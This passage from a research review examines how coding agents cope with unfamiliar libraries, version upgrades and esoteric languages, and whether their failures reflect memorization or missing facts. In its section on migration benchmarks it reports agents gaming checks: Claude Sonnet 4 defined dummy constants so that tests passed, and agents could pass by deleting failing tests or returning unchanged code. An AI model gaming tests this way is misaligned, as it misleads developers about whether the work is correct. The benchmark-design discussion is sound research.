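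Claude Code's 34.2% depends heavily on one small field, retrieval, where it passed 62.5% of the tasks and no model without tools passed any. The scores there suggest that retrieval has only about eight functions. If every function counted equally, Claude Code would score a little under 30%. Its weakest field was reinforcement learning, at 13.6%.

Claude Code also used about 620,000 tokens per function, roughly 350 times as many as Sonnet 4.5 without tools. The agents could both read the source and run the code, so the benchmark doesn't show how much each helped.

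Jiang and colleagues found that about a third of the errors made by a model without tools were calls to functions that don't exist or calls with invalid arguments. In one case, a model invented several methods for the `FixedKLController` class, including `compute_kl_divergence`. An agent can avoid this by opening the file that defines the class.

The second-largest group of errors broke the framework's rules about data, and these errors are harder to look up. For example, one framework stores a score for every token of a text but an accuracy for the text as a whole. The model combined the two as if they had the same form. The task did not state this convention.

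Claude Code made similar mistakes when the team asked it to build a whole project on verl, a framework for training models. It got the overall structure right, but one module produced data in a form that the next didn't accept. Some of the code was valid but didn't match the order in which the framework does things. The team fixed each crash by hand and ran the project again, so the study describes the errors without giving a success rate.

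Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, and a current agent would probably do better on all of this. It is hard to say how much better, partly because newer models may have learned these frameworks in training.

### Keeping lessons between tasks

Agents usually don't retain what they discover from one session to the next. *EsoLang-Bench*'s exercises suited agents partly because the files stayed in place, so a generator, once built, helped with dozens of exercises.

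*Learning from Execution* presents MemCoder, a system that keeps such lessons for a library. It adds a memory to an ordinary search over documentation:

1. The search finds documentation for the request, and MemCoder adds what it has stored about those functions and about similar past requests.
2. The model writes an answer, and the tests run.
3. If the answer passes, MemCoder saves the code as an example for each function, for pairs of functions where one's output goes into the other, and for the task as a whole.
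4. If it fails, a language model judges what the answer got wrong and writes a short guideline.

MemCoder ranks past tasks by their similarity to the new request, multiplied by a measure of how useful they have been:

(passes + 1) / (passes + failures + 2)

A new memory starts at 1/2. After three successes and one failure, its value is 4/6, or about 0.67.

MemCoder raised pass@1 by an average of 18.4 points on the ndonnx and numba-cuda tasks, across five models and three search methods. It learned, for example, to convert raw inputs with `ndonnx.asarray` before calling other functions, the step DeepSeek-Coder left out even with perfect documentation.

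The strongest evidence for storing lessons comes from a comparison with oracle documentation, meaning exactly the right pages for each task. GLM-4-Plus, a large model from the Chinese company Zhipu, solved 56.2% of the ndonnx tasks with those pages. It solved 33.1% with pages from a search, and 69.2% when MemCoder was added to that search. Examples of working code evidently provided something the pages didn't, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that examples were the most useful kind of documentation.

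But MemCoder learns from the same benchmark tests that score its answers. A team would need good tests for each task before it could learn as much. The lessons can also be wrong. The researchers checked 150 records by hand and judged 81% of them correct, but only 70% of the guidelines about whole tasks.

Some of the gain may come from adapting earlier solutions. When the researchers removed the memory of past tasks, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 46% to 16% on numba-cuda, while GLM-4-Plus lost less than 3 points. GLM-4-Plus lost about 18 points without the memory of individual functions. Llama seems to have depended on having a similar solved task to follow.

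### Libraries written by other agents

A newly written library is about as unfamiliar as possible, since no model can have seen it in training. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models from autumn 2026 write 15 libraries for jobs such as handling tables of data or parsing web pages. Three smaller models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash) then used these libraries on 242 programming problems. For comparison, they also attempted the problems with an established library, such as pandas, and with no library.

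Orlanski and colleagues measured the share of tests passed and how simple the programs were. On their simplicity scale, 100 means a program is no larger or more complex than an expert's solution, and 50 means it is about twice as large.

| Library | Tests passed | Simplicity | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.6% | 64.5 | $0.17 |
| Written by GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 58.7 | $0.16 |
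| Written by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.9% | 42.0 | $0.18 |
| Established library | 85.4% | 61.5 | $0.24 |
| None | 86.4% | 46.3 | $0.10 |

The agents did as well with a brand-new library as with a famous one, which is encouraging. However, every problem could be solved without a library, so an agent could pass the tests by writing the functionality by hand, and the simplicity scores show that agents did much of the work without the library. The new libraries were also partly familiar, because in 11 of the 15 cases the designers had reproduced the main ideas of the established library. An agent that knows clap, a Rust library for building command-line tools, would recognise most of a new library modelled on it.

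Some failures did come from missing facts. Orlanski and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna examine 810 programs that failed some tests and were larger than the expert's version. The most common cause, in 188 programs, was that the agent had found the right function but missed a fact needed to use it correctly, such as a default or a required setting. No human checked these judgements.

### Agents look for what they already expect

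Orlanski and colleagues also recorded how agents searched the established libraries, which bears on Cipollone and colleagues' worry that agents look something up only when they notice a gap in their knowledge. When the prompt only asked GPT-5.6 Luna to use the library and write little code, the model did not open the library's files in 24% of attempts, all of them with well-known libraries. With pandas, for example, it skipped the files in 76% of attempts and usually imported the library from memory.

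When agents did search, between 64% and 87% of their search terms looked like names from code, and at most a fifth shared a word with the task. They were mostly checking functions they already had in mind, so they were likely to miss useful functions they had never heard of.

In one problem using tantivy, a text search library, the agent needed stemming, which treats words like "run" and "running" as the same. Luna, set to low reasoning effort, searched for `Stemmer` but displayed only the first 100 lines of results, which cut off the part it needed. It concluded that tantivy had no stemming and scored zero. All six attempts at medium or high effort found the built-in stemmer and scored between 79 and 96.

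High effort raised the share of tests Luna passed from 51% to 85%, the number of library files it read from 2 to 15, and the cost per problem from 2 to 15 cents. More detailed instructions also helped it use the library. The fullest prompt told Luna to read the documentation first, match each requirement to a library function, and search the source before deciding that a function didn't exist. With that prompt, Luna never saw 5% of the library features that the expert's solutions used, compared with 36% with the short prompt.

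## Can agents move an existing project to a new library version?

Agents can reliably move a project to a new library version when failing tests show them what broke, but they are much less reliable when they have to find the affected code themselves. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, repaired 99 of 100 Python projects whose own tests exposed the breakage. On a harder set of upgrades from 2026, graded with hidden tests, the best agent completed about half.

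### How migration differs from writing new code

Someone upgrading an old project to seaborn 0.13 has to know how the new version works, as they would for a new program, and also has to find every place in the code that relies on something 0.13 changed. Searching for the library's name doesn't find them all. *MigrateLib* (2025) describes a tool for replacing one Python library with a similar one, a task that the 2023 benchmark PyMigBench also covers. If a project has no tests, the tool misses files that need changing but don't import the library, such as a file that uses an object another file created with the library.

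An agent can update most of a project's library calls and still leave many tests failing. *Using Copilot Agent Mode to Automate Library Migration* (2025) tested GPT-4o on moving ten projects to version 2 of SQLAlchemy, a database library. The agent migrated more than 80% of what needed migrating in eight projects, but only five projects passed more than 80% of their tests afterwards.

Some library changes cause no obvious errors. For example, few test suites would detect seaborn's new default colours. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a case at Spotify in which an automated upgrade passed the company's safety checks and then failed in production.

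Most single updates need no repair, according to *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* (2026), so benchmarks of difficult upgrades cover a minority of cases. But problems can accumulate when updates are postponed. For *TimeMachine-bench*, Fujii, Morishita and colleagues (2026) took Python projects with passing tests and updated all their libraries to July 2025 versions. At least one test then failed in 36.8% of the projects.

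### 203 upgrades that needed a person

Programs such as Dependabot check for new versions of the libraries a project uses. When one appears, the program opens a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can accept, to update the version number. Luo and colleagues searched GitHub for accepted pull requests of this kind to which a person had added code or test changes. From 4,660 candidates they built DepBench, a benchmark of 203 tasks in five package ecosystems: 68 from npm and Yarn (JavaScript), 65 from Maven (Java), 40 from Go, 20 from Cargo (Rust) and 10 from Python.

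One request upgraded glob, a library that finds files whose names match a pattern, from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3 in a JavaScript project called js-wacz. The old code imported glob as a single object and called its `sync` function. In version 10, the function has a name of its own, so a developer made two changes:

- `import glob from 'glob'` became `import { globSync } from 'glob'`
- `glob.sync(path)` became `globSync(path)`

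The developer also updated the project's test file, which used the old call. Luo and colleagues split each request into the version change, the repair and the updated tests.

Real requests often contain unrelated edits, so a task entered the benchmark only if four runs came out as follows:

1. The old project passes, so it worked before the upgrade.
2. The new version with the updated tests, but without the repair, fails. The js-wacz code still calls `glob.sync`, which the new import no longer provides.
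3. The new version with the repair and the updated tests passes, so the repair fixes the damage.
4. The repair and the updated tests without the new version fail, because glob 8 has no `globSync`. The repair therefore belongs to the upgrade and isn't an ordinary bug fix.

Each agent received the old project and a standard instruction to upgrade the library, and had an hour to do it. It could download packages and read documentation, but could not open the project's GitHub pages or see the updated tests. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with one run per task. Copilot CLI is GitHub's command-line agent, and OpenCode is another harness.

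| Model | Copilot CLI | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.3% | 48.8% | 34.5% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | not tested | 41.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.1% | not tested | 28.1% | 26.1% |

All agents failed the same 65 tasks. The one-task gap between Copilot CLI and Codex is negligible, but GPT-5.5 solved 30 more tasks in Copilot CLI than in Claude Code. In Claude Code, it failed to install or build the project 38 times, compared with 9 in Copilot CLI, and ran out of time 21 times, compared with 10. It also misdiagnosed the problem more often (39 times, compared with 25), but left the migration incomplete about equally often (39 and 43). The harness seems to have mattered more for getting a working build than for completing the migration.

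These models date from the first half of 2026 or thereabouts, and stronger ones have come out since.

### What agents read, and which tasks were hard

Agents learned about the new version mainly from the installed package and from test runs. With GPT-5.5, they inspected the library's code in 151 to 178 of the 203 tasks, depending on the harness. Their use of release notes, migration guides and other documentation varied more, from 18 tasks in Copilot CLI to 97 in Codex, although the two harnesses scored almost the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash in Claude Code consulted documentation in 120 tasks and solved 28.1%. These results don't show that documentation is unhelpful, since agents may consult it mostly when they are already struggling.

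Tasks were harder when the upgrade changed more of the project's behaviour. GPT-5.5 failed in all four harnesses on 29 of the 55 tasks whose hidden tests combined several kinds of change, and on 8 of the 47 where only test data or set-up had changed. The best agent solved 49.3% of all tasks. It solved 42% of the 156 tasks whose tests check changed behaviour directly and 72% of the other 47.

### Why the runs failed

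Luo and colleagues had two models label all 1,262 failed runs, with a third settling disagreements. A run could get several labels. The most common was incomplete migration (36.5%), where the agent had started the right upgrade but left some code, a wrapper or a generated file unmigrated. The next most common were code that ran but behaved wrongly (31.5%) and a wrong diagnosis (28.6%). The two labelling models agreed only moderately, so these shares are rough.

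The two cases that Luo and colleagues describe in detail suggest another cause. In the first, a Go library for GitLab changed the type of its IDs from `int` to `int64`. GPT-5.5, in both Codex and Copilot CLI, updated the code that calls the library but left a helper function that converts the IDs back to `int`. The hidden tests expected `int64` there too, so both runs failed. Luo and colleagues treat this as an incomplete migration, but the library's migration guide, which they quote, lists converting back to `int` as one of two acceptable options. The agents may have chosen differently from the maintainers, and the instruction didn't specify which option the tests required.

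The other case is harder to excuse. ArcadeDB, a database, upgraded the engine that runs its Gremlin queries. In the new engine, adding one to the largest 64-bit integer raises an overflow error. Both agents wrote code to preserve the old behaviour, but the hidden test required the error. The project's existing test still required the old result, though, so it would have misled an agent that relied on it. When an old test fails during a migration, the test itself may need to change.

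### Missing facts or missed places?

DepBench can't distinguish an agent that doesn't know the new version from one that knows it but doesn't apply the change everywhere. *GhostAPI-V* (Zhang, Liu and Gao, 2026) comes closer to doing so. It uses 48 changes to the internal interfaces of eight Python projects, including Flask and Django, and the agent has to update the code that uses each interface. For example, when Flask replaced its JSON encoder settings with a provider object, the calling code had to install the new object and drop the old setting, and an agent can easily do one and forget the other.

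Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 192 first attempts. The agents then revised every attempt five times, each time from the same starting point but with different help.

| Help with the revision | Passed hidden tests |
|---|---|
| First attempt, before any revision | 37.5% |
| Only a request to correct it | 52.1% |
| Failures from a separate set of tests | 58.3% |
| Test failures, plus the interface's old and new code | 62.5% |
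| The same, plus a list of new usages still missing | 67.7% |
| The same, plus a list of old usages still present | 77.1% |

The lists were written from the interface's old and new code and contained no facts beyond it. Agents that had all the facts still failed 37.5% of the time, and the two lists together cut that to 22.9%. Some of the gain comes from a person having worked out what the change required, not just from help finding the places to edit. The agents couldn't run code, and with a shell they might have found some of the leftover old usages themselves. The effect of the final step, listing old usages, is the least certain, since one of the two statistical analyses doesn't rule out an effect of zero.

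Better access to documentation helps agents only slightly. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 178 migration tasks in which the new library version was already installed. Adding web search changed eight models' scores by −2.3 to +5.0 points, with an average gain of 1.3. GPT-5.4 in Codex rose from 44.4% to 48.6% when the prompt urged it to search. Flawed tasks may be part of the reason for the small gains, as Luo and colleagues found one labelled as a migration that was really an unrelated rewrite.

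In Fujii and colleagues' 100 projects, by contrast, the models could run tests that a person had already adapted to the new versions, so each failure pointed to something that still needed fixing. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 99 of the projects and GPT-4o solved 76. These upgrades were easier, with a median repair of two lines, and the team had excluded any that took a person more than two hours. Even so, the result suggests that models' weak grasp of library versions is manageable once something shows them where to look.

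Agents can also overlook code they have been given. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of rewriting an old system, sorted 100 failures by cause. In 42, the agent had migrated the core of a feature but not the neighbouring parts, such as reports or email notifications, even when the prompt included them. Only 6 were faulty implementations.

Strong agents seem to have more trouble applying a change completely than learning what changed. The evidence is weaker for poorly documented libraries, which these studies mostly didn't include.

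### A guide for upgrading

Luo and colleagues turned their findings into DepUpgrader, a short guide that the agent receives with the task. It tells the agent to:

1. confirm that the project really uses the new version
2. read migration notes for that version, or the installed code, and write down each old usage with its replacement
3. search the whole project for the old usages, including aliases and wrappers
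4. make the smallest consistent set of edits
5. run the tests, then search again for anything left over

With the guide, GPT-5.5 solved 115 tasks in Copilot CLI instead of 100, which raised its success rate from 49.3% to 56.7%. In Codex it solved 105 instead of 99, a difference that could be chance. Luo and colleagues wrote the guide after studying failures on these same tasks, so it may help less elsewhere. Because the guide combines reading with searching, the results don't show which of the two helped.

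### How an unchanged project can pass every test

When a developer fixes a bug, a test that failed before the fix passes after it. Many migrations have no such test, because the program is supposed to behave exactly as before. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on 20 migrations of whole projects to another language, framework, platform or build system, for example from C to Rust. These are much larger jobs than a library upgrade, and agents had 6 to 30 hours for each. The tests compared the migrated program's behavior with recordings of the original's. An agent that handed back the original unchanged would therefore pass every test, and adding more tests wouldn't help. The paper calls this flaw "blindness".

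They therefore graded in three stages. A model first read the old and new code and judged whether the old technology was really gone. The program then had to pass all its recorded checks, which totaled 130,118 across all the tasks. Finally, six coding agents each had an hour to find a remaining difference and prove it with a test that passed on the original and failed on the new version.

Of 520 runs by eight models from 2026, only 28 passed all three stages. In 252 runs, the agent completed the migration but broke something. In another 30, it passed every recorded check but did not produce a migration that the judge accepted. The best set-up, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting, had 5 of its 20 migrations accepted.

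The grading is very strict, so 5.4% understates how much useful work the agents did. Of the 340 runs with a genuine migration, 58% passed at least 99% of the checks but only 26% passed them all. Four models that moved a website from the Vue framework to React failed the same single check out of 21,769, because the home page's address changed from `/#/` to `/`. The change is small, but it breaks people's bookmarks. The judge could also be strict. Five of the 30 runs it caught had rewritten a C library in Rust statement by statement, keeping the manual memory management that the move was meant to remove.

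The problem is milder for ordinary upgrades. None of DepBench's four runs combines the old project with the updated tests, so an agent that changed nothing might pass some tasks. That agent would fail js-wacz, where the updated test itself calls `globSync`. Luo and colleagues say they also reviewed the tests for this risk.

Earlier benchmarks of Java upgrades had to deal with similar shortcuts. *MigrationBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,102 projects written for Java 8 and checked that the compiled program used the newer Java. On 300 selected projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 71.7% to Java 17, but only 53.3% when the libraries also had to move to their latest major versions. An agent could also pass by deleting a failing test or the code it tests, so *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) rejected any migration that lowered the share of code that the tests run by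 more than five percentage points. The best of its seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, migrated 52.3% of 228 projects.

A coverage rule doesn't catch every shortcut. In one project from Fujii and colleagues' study, a new version of pysnmp, a library for managing network devices, had moved some constants to a different module. Claude Sonnet 4 tried several locations without finding the right one, then defined dummy constants instead. The tests passed, but any untested code that relied on the real values was now wrong.

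## Do these failures show memorization or missing facts?

Missing facts explain most failures when a model has to answer immediately without documentation. When the model has documentation, many of the remaining failures reflect limited skill at combining facts, which varies greatly between models. Memorization also affects results, and in the best-controlled test it raised the share of tasks that models solved by about 8 percentage points. But the usual way to detect memorization, renaming everything in a task and checking whether the score falls, measures it poorly.

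### Three things a model could lack

A model needs memorization to get a library's names right. A programmer can't deduce that seaborn calls its smoothing parameter `bw_adjust`, and has to remember the name or look it up. A model that gets the name wrong has memorized too little. When researchers describe memorization as a problem, they usually mean that models do well on familiar code by repeating patterns from training, and have little general programming skill to apply to unfamiliar code.

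On an unfamiliar library, every model lacks facts, meaning the names, signatures and rules of the library. The question is what else it lacks:

- the skill of applying facts that it has, such as combining two documented functions in the right order
- a strategy for finding facts out, which includes noticing a gap, knowing where to look and choosing what to try

Each possibility predicts different results.

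| Experiment | Lacks only facts | Also lacks the skill to apply them | Also lacks a strategy for finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare library, no documentation | Low score | Low score | Low score |
| Exactly the right documentation in the prompt | Score recovers | Score stays low | Score recovers |
| Fine-tuning on other functions | No gain | Gain when documentation is in the prompt | No gain |
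| Familiar library under new names, with documentation | Little change | Score falls | Little change |
| Tools for searching and running code | Score recovers | Score stays low | Score stays low |

Low scores on rare libraries don't show whether a model relies on memorization or only lacks facts about those libraries. Even an able programmer would fail to guess the names of obscure cloud functions without a manual, and that failure wouldn't mean the programmer had only memorized how to code.

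Experiments with documentation and fine-tuning separate the explanations better, but the results are mixed. A small model given documentation solved most short tasks built around one new function, which suggests it had been missing facts. Even with documentation, though, small models failed most tasks that combined several functions, so they seem to lack skill as well. Fine-tuning on other functions also helped only when the documentation was in the prompt, as one would expect if it improved a skill, although some of that gain came from learning to call the function the test required.

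### The argument from esoteric languages

Sharma and Chopra made the strongest case for memorization with their exercises in Brainfuck and other esoteric languages. Their original abstract describes high scores on standard coding tests as increasingly reflecting "memorization rather than genuine reasoning". The argument has five steps:

1. Leading models score 85% to 95% on standard coding tests.
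2. Esoteric languages need the same basic operations as ordinary ones, so the same exercise should test the same reasoning.
3. These languages have 1,000 to 100,000 times less training data than Python, and AI companies have no commercial reason to train on them. Models therefore can't rely on memory.
4. Models score only 0% to 11% in these languages, and solve nothing above the easiest of four difficulty levels.
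5. So the high scores on standard tests come from memory more than from reasoning.

This is a stronger argument than one based on scarce data alone, because the prompts included documentation for each language, so the models failed even with the facts available.

Step 2 is the weak point. Two languages can have the same basic operations but differ greatly in how hard they are to write. Adding two integers takes one short line in Python, while the Brainfuck program that Claude Opus 4.6 eventually generated for it was 24,500 bytes long. The social-media user jaseg (2026) objected that the study didn't measure how much harder the exercises become for people in these languages. Their designers meant them to be hard to use, so people would do worse in them too. Without a human comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to models.

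The errors fit this objection. On their project page, Sharma and Chopra report that 83.9% of the Brainfuck failures were valid programs that gave the wrong output, and they conclude that models understand the syntax but fail at algorithmic reasoning. But the best models solved all the same exercises in Python, so they evidently knew the algorithms. A model that lost track of which memory cell held which number would make the same errors.

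Sharma and Chopra also found that solved examples in the prompt barely raised scores. They infer that examples mainly activate what a model learned in training and don't teach it anything new. That goes too far, because examples were the most useful kind of documentation when small models had to call new Python functions. But examples may teach a new function much more easily when the model already knows the language around it.

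### What the later results changed

Results on the project page had suggested that tools mattered. Agents with an interpreter scored about twice as high as models without one, and OpenAI's Codex reached 13.8% on Brainfuck. In the later study, agents had a persistent workspace and unlimited runs, and GPT-5.4 solved nearly every exercise.

That is hard to reconcile with step 5, at least for GPT-5.4. A model that could only repeat memorized Python solutions would not have worked out how to write correct programs in four strange languages. GPT-5.4's low score in a single attempt mostly reflects how hard it is to write Brainfuck without running it.

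Part of the original claim still holds, though. The best agents did far worse on Brainfuck when they couldn't generate the code from Python, so their skill seems to depend on working in a familiar language. Hobbyists have published many programs that translate other languages into Brainfuck, so the models may have seen this approach in training. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom wrote the original study, acknowledge that they can't inspect the training data of closed models. They don't claim that the languages were entirely new to the models, and describe the results as evidence about how agents adapt.

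The claim is also better supported for weaker models. The six agents in the later study scored within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, from 73.0% to 79.6%, but were 88.4 points apart on the esoteric languages. A high score on a standard test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will perform in unfamiliar settings. This doesn't show that the score mostly reflects memorization, since GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 had similar scores on the standard test but very different results on the esoteric languages.

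### A language that nobody has published

Testing models on an invented language that is kept private can remove most doubts about training data. CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) does this, and because it provides no manual, it tests more directly how a model finds out what it doesn't know. The model gets a list of the language's symbols, one example program with its output, and a simple problem such as printing the Fibonacci sequence. It then has 50 messages to run experiments and find a solution.

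The benchmark has six levels of difficulty with five problems each. A model can solve the easiest level by matching the pattern of the example, while the hardest requires features that the example doesn't show. A model earns 100 points for solving a problem on its first message and loses 2 points for each further message. Of the first 16 models tested, 9 solved exactly 5 of the 30 problems, as a model would by solving only the easiest level. They averaged between 12.5 and 16.7 points per problem, where 16.7 means solving all five on the first message. None of these nine seems to have learned much of the language from its experiments.

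The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may do much better. The design also leaves unclear whether a model failed because it chose uninformative experiments or because it learned the rules but couldn't apply them. Giving models the full manual in some runs would show which.

### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Another way to test for memorization is to change a task that models do well, so that remembered answers no longer fit. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) does this with 11 kinds of task. For programming, it introduces ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it counts list positions from one instead of zero, so `[10, 20, 30][1]` is 10 instead of 20. For arithmetic, it uses sums in other number bases. In base 9, 14 + 25 is 40 instead of 39, because 4 + 5 makes a carry.

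GPT-4 and three other models of the time generally did much worse on the altered tasks. To check whether the models understood the new rule, the researchers asked simpler questions, such as what a short list lookup returns in ThonPy. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the full task, so it could interpret the rule but couldn't apply it reliably.

Even among the altered tasks, models did better on familiar ones. They added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 16 is. Giving them up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between ordinary and altered tasks but didn't close it. Still, models usually beat random guessing on the altered tasks, and those that did better on the ordinary version of a task usually did better on the altered one. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting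 can coexist. They suspect that people would also do worse on altered tasks under time pressure but would recover with time to think, though they didn't test this.

Testing a model on an altered rule is more like giving it a changed library than a new one, because the rule conflicts with one it has already learned. A low score can therefore mean that the model fell back on the old rule or that its skills are weak. Strong models now fall back on old rules less in short programs, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with swapped symbols showed.

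In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took tests from public Python projects, hid the value that each test expected, and asked seven models to work it out from the code. They then had a language model rewrite the inputs and outputs without changing the program's logic. All seven models did worse on the rewritten versions, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that models partly rely on memory.

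That is a reasonable reading, but the new values may also have been harder to compute. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 69.1% even when its prompt contained exactly the files it needed. Missing facts can't explain the remaining 31%, so this is good evidence that models of 2025 had trouble following a program's state across several files. The models could only read the code, whereas an agent could run the test.

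### Why a drop after renaming is hard to interpret

Renaming is the test most relevant to libraries, because much of what a model needs to know about a library is its names. Researchers replace every name in a task and, if the model's score falls, treat the drop as evidence of memorization. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that inference is sound.

They used TLA+, a formal language engineers use to describe how a system may behave, so that a program called a model checker can search for design errors. Public TLA+ code is scarce, and a language model may have memorized much of it. The language models had to write a specification from an English description. For 111 such tasks, the team replaced every name chosen by the specification's author with a random one of the same length, so that `TypeOK`, for example, became `Octvcq`. They then confirmed with the model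 checker that the renamed specifications still worked.

The table shows the share of correct answers under two ways of grading. Grading by behaviour covers only 90 of the tasks.

| Model | Grading | Original names | Random names | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By name | 28.3% | 18.2% | 10.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By behaviour | 38.4% | 35.3% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5 | By name | 9.2% | 7.0% | 2.2 points |
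| GPT-5 | By behaviour | 10.9% | 10.9% | 0.0 points |

The benchmark usually grades by looking up the required properties by name, but in 78 of the 111 tasks the description leaves out at least one of those names. A model can guess `TypeOK`, a convention among TLA+ users, but not `Octvcq`. Under this method, about a third of Opus 4.8's success seems to come from memory, but any model would have fallen to zero on those 78 tasks, as Opus 4.8 did from 11.3%.

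The team wrote a grader that ignores names and compares the answer's behaviour with that of the original specification. With this grader, the drop for Opus 4.8 shrank to 3.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 7.3, which includes zero. GPT-5 showed no drop, with an interval from −3.6 to 3.3, but it solved so few tasks that its score had little room to fall, so its result is weaker evidence than it looks.

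Library benchmarks can have the same flaw, as NovelAPIBench does when its requests leave out the name of the function that an answer must call. Some apparent failures to know a library, or to reason about it, are failures to guess what the grader requires.

### Separating memory from the cost of strange names

Even the 3.1 points may not reflect memorization, because random names could make a task harder for a model that has never seen it. To measure this effect, Bisharat and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, each on a different half of the tasks, so that for any given task, one copy had seen it and the other hadn't. They did the same with Google's Gemma 4 31B.

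On tasks that a copy had never seen, renaming lowered Qwen's score by 4.9 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 8.4. Gemma's fell by 1.3, with an interval that includes zero. The copies had no memory of these tasks, so strange names alone can lower a score. Qwen's drop was larger, at 9.8 points, on the tasks where no answer hit the length limit, so it didn't happen just because random names take up more of a limited answer length.

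Memory can explain only the extra drop on tasks that a copy had seen, which was 3.3 points for Qwen and 3.6 for Gemma, and both intervals include zero. Memory clearly helped the models solve tasks, though. With the original names, the copy that had trained on a task solved it more often than the copy that hadn't, by 7.6 points for Qwen and 8.0 for Gemma, and neither interval includes zero. Qwen's advantage was still 4.2 points after renaming. Fine-tuning on a task also made the models assign a higher probability to the text of its original specification, and renaming removed about half of that gain. But 90 tasks were too few to measure reliably how much renaming reduced the benefit of memory.

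Fine-tuning on each task three times may produce weaker memorization than the original training, particularly of code that appears in many places. Renaming keeps the structure of the specification and most ordinary words in the description, so a model could still remember the design. The drop in performance after renaming can therefore understate memorization. It can also overstate it, because the strange names themselves can make the task harder.

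### Remembering what code does

Models do sometimes remember a program's logic without its wording. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, gave four open models the opening of functions from their training data and compared what they wrote with the originals. A function counts as functionally memorized if three conditions hold:

- the model's version gives the same results as the original on at least 80% of test inputs
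- its text is clearly different, with a score below 0.75 on a standard measure of overlap
- a reference model that is as similar as possible, but hasn't trained on that code, fails to write an equivalent function

The last condition matters most because many functions have an obvious solution, which a model may find by reasoning. Only a difference between the model and its reference, usually an earlier saved state of the same model, is evidence of memory. To compare behaviour, a coding agent built an environment in which each function could run, then tried it on about ten inputs.

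Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and the data. Comparing text alone would have missed more than 90% of the functions whose behaviour the model reproduced but the reference didn't. The 32-billion-weight OLMo-3 model memorized 20% to 70% more than the 7-billion-weight one.

These rates are low, given that each prompt contained the real beginning of the function. They may undercount memorization, because they exclude functions that the reference model had already learned. They also don't measure memorization of patterns that thousands of files share, such as the usual way to load a table with pandas. Meeus and colleagues found that functions were more likely to be memorized when the training data contained many similar versions of them. Such repetition probably also explains why models know popular library calls so well, so it can be useful.

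### What different models lack

For the small open models in the earlier experiments, missing facts were the largest problem and lack of skill the second largest. With documentation, the models no longer invented names but still left out steps, and tools didn't make up for the missing steps.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini are in between. On Brainfuck, written advice barely helped them, but a small library of working parts did. They could follow the strategy once they were given the tools, but they couldn't build the tools themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed even with the library, which suggests that it lacked skill rather than facts or advice.

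GPT-5.4 had both the skill and the strategy those exercises required. Strong agents have different problems in real projects. They search mainly for functions they already have in mind, and during upgrades they often leave old calls in place after reading the new interface. Neither problem looks like memorization in the critics' sense. The narrow searches show poor strategy, and the unfinished upgrades are partly due to a lack of thoroughness.

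### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The clearest test would present the same library under its real names and under invented ones. Patel and colleagues ran a similar test by renaming VisProg's functions, which barely changed GPT-4's score when the prompt contained worked examples. But VisProg had only 20 functions. A test for current models would need a larger library and a comparison that accounts for the difficulty strange names add on their own.

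Researchers could take one popular library and one released after the model's training cutoff. For each, a program would make a copy with every public name replaced, and the library's own tests would confirm that the copy works. Models would then do the same tasks with all four, with full documentation, and a grader would check only what the code does. The effect of memory would be:

(real − invented names, popular library) − (real − invented names, new library)

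If the score fell from 85% to 75% on the popular library and from 70% to 64% on the new one, strange names would account for about 6 points of the popular library's 10-point drop and memory for about 4.

Further runs on the renamed copy could separate the other explanations. If the model failed with full documentation, that would suggest it lacks the necessary skill, as long as the tasks were sound. Giving it an installed package and a shell instead of documentation would test whether it can find the facts itself. Without any of this help, it should score close to zero, and any higher score would show how many tasks it can pass without using the library.

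A strong model might still recognise seaborn under invented names because the functions would behave the same way. Asking the model afterwards which library it had used would catch some of these cases.
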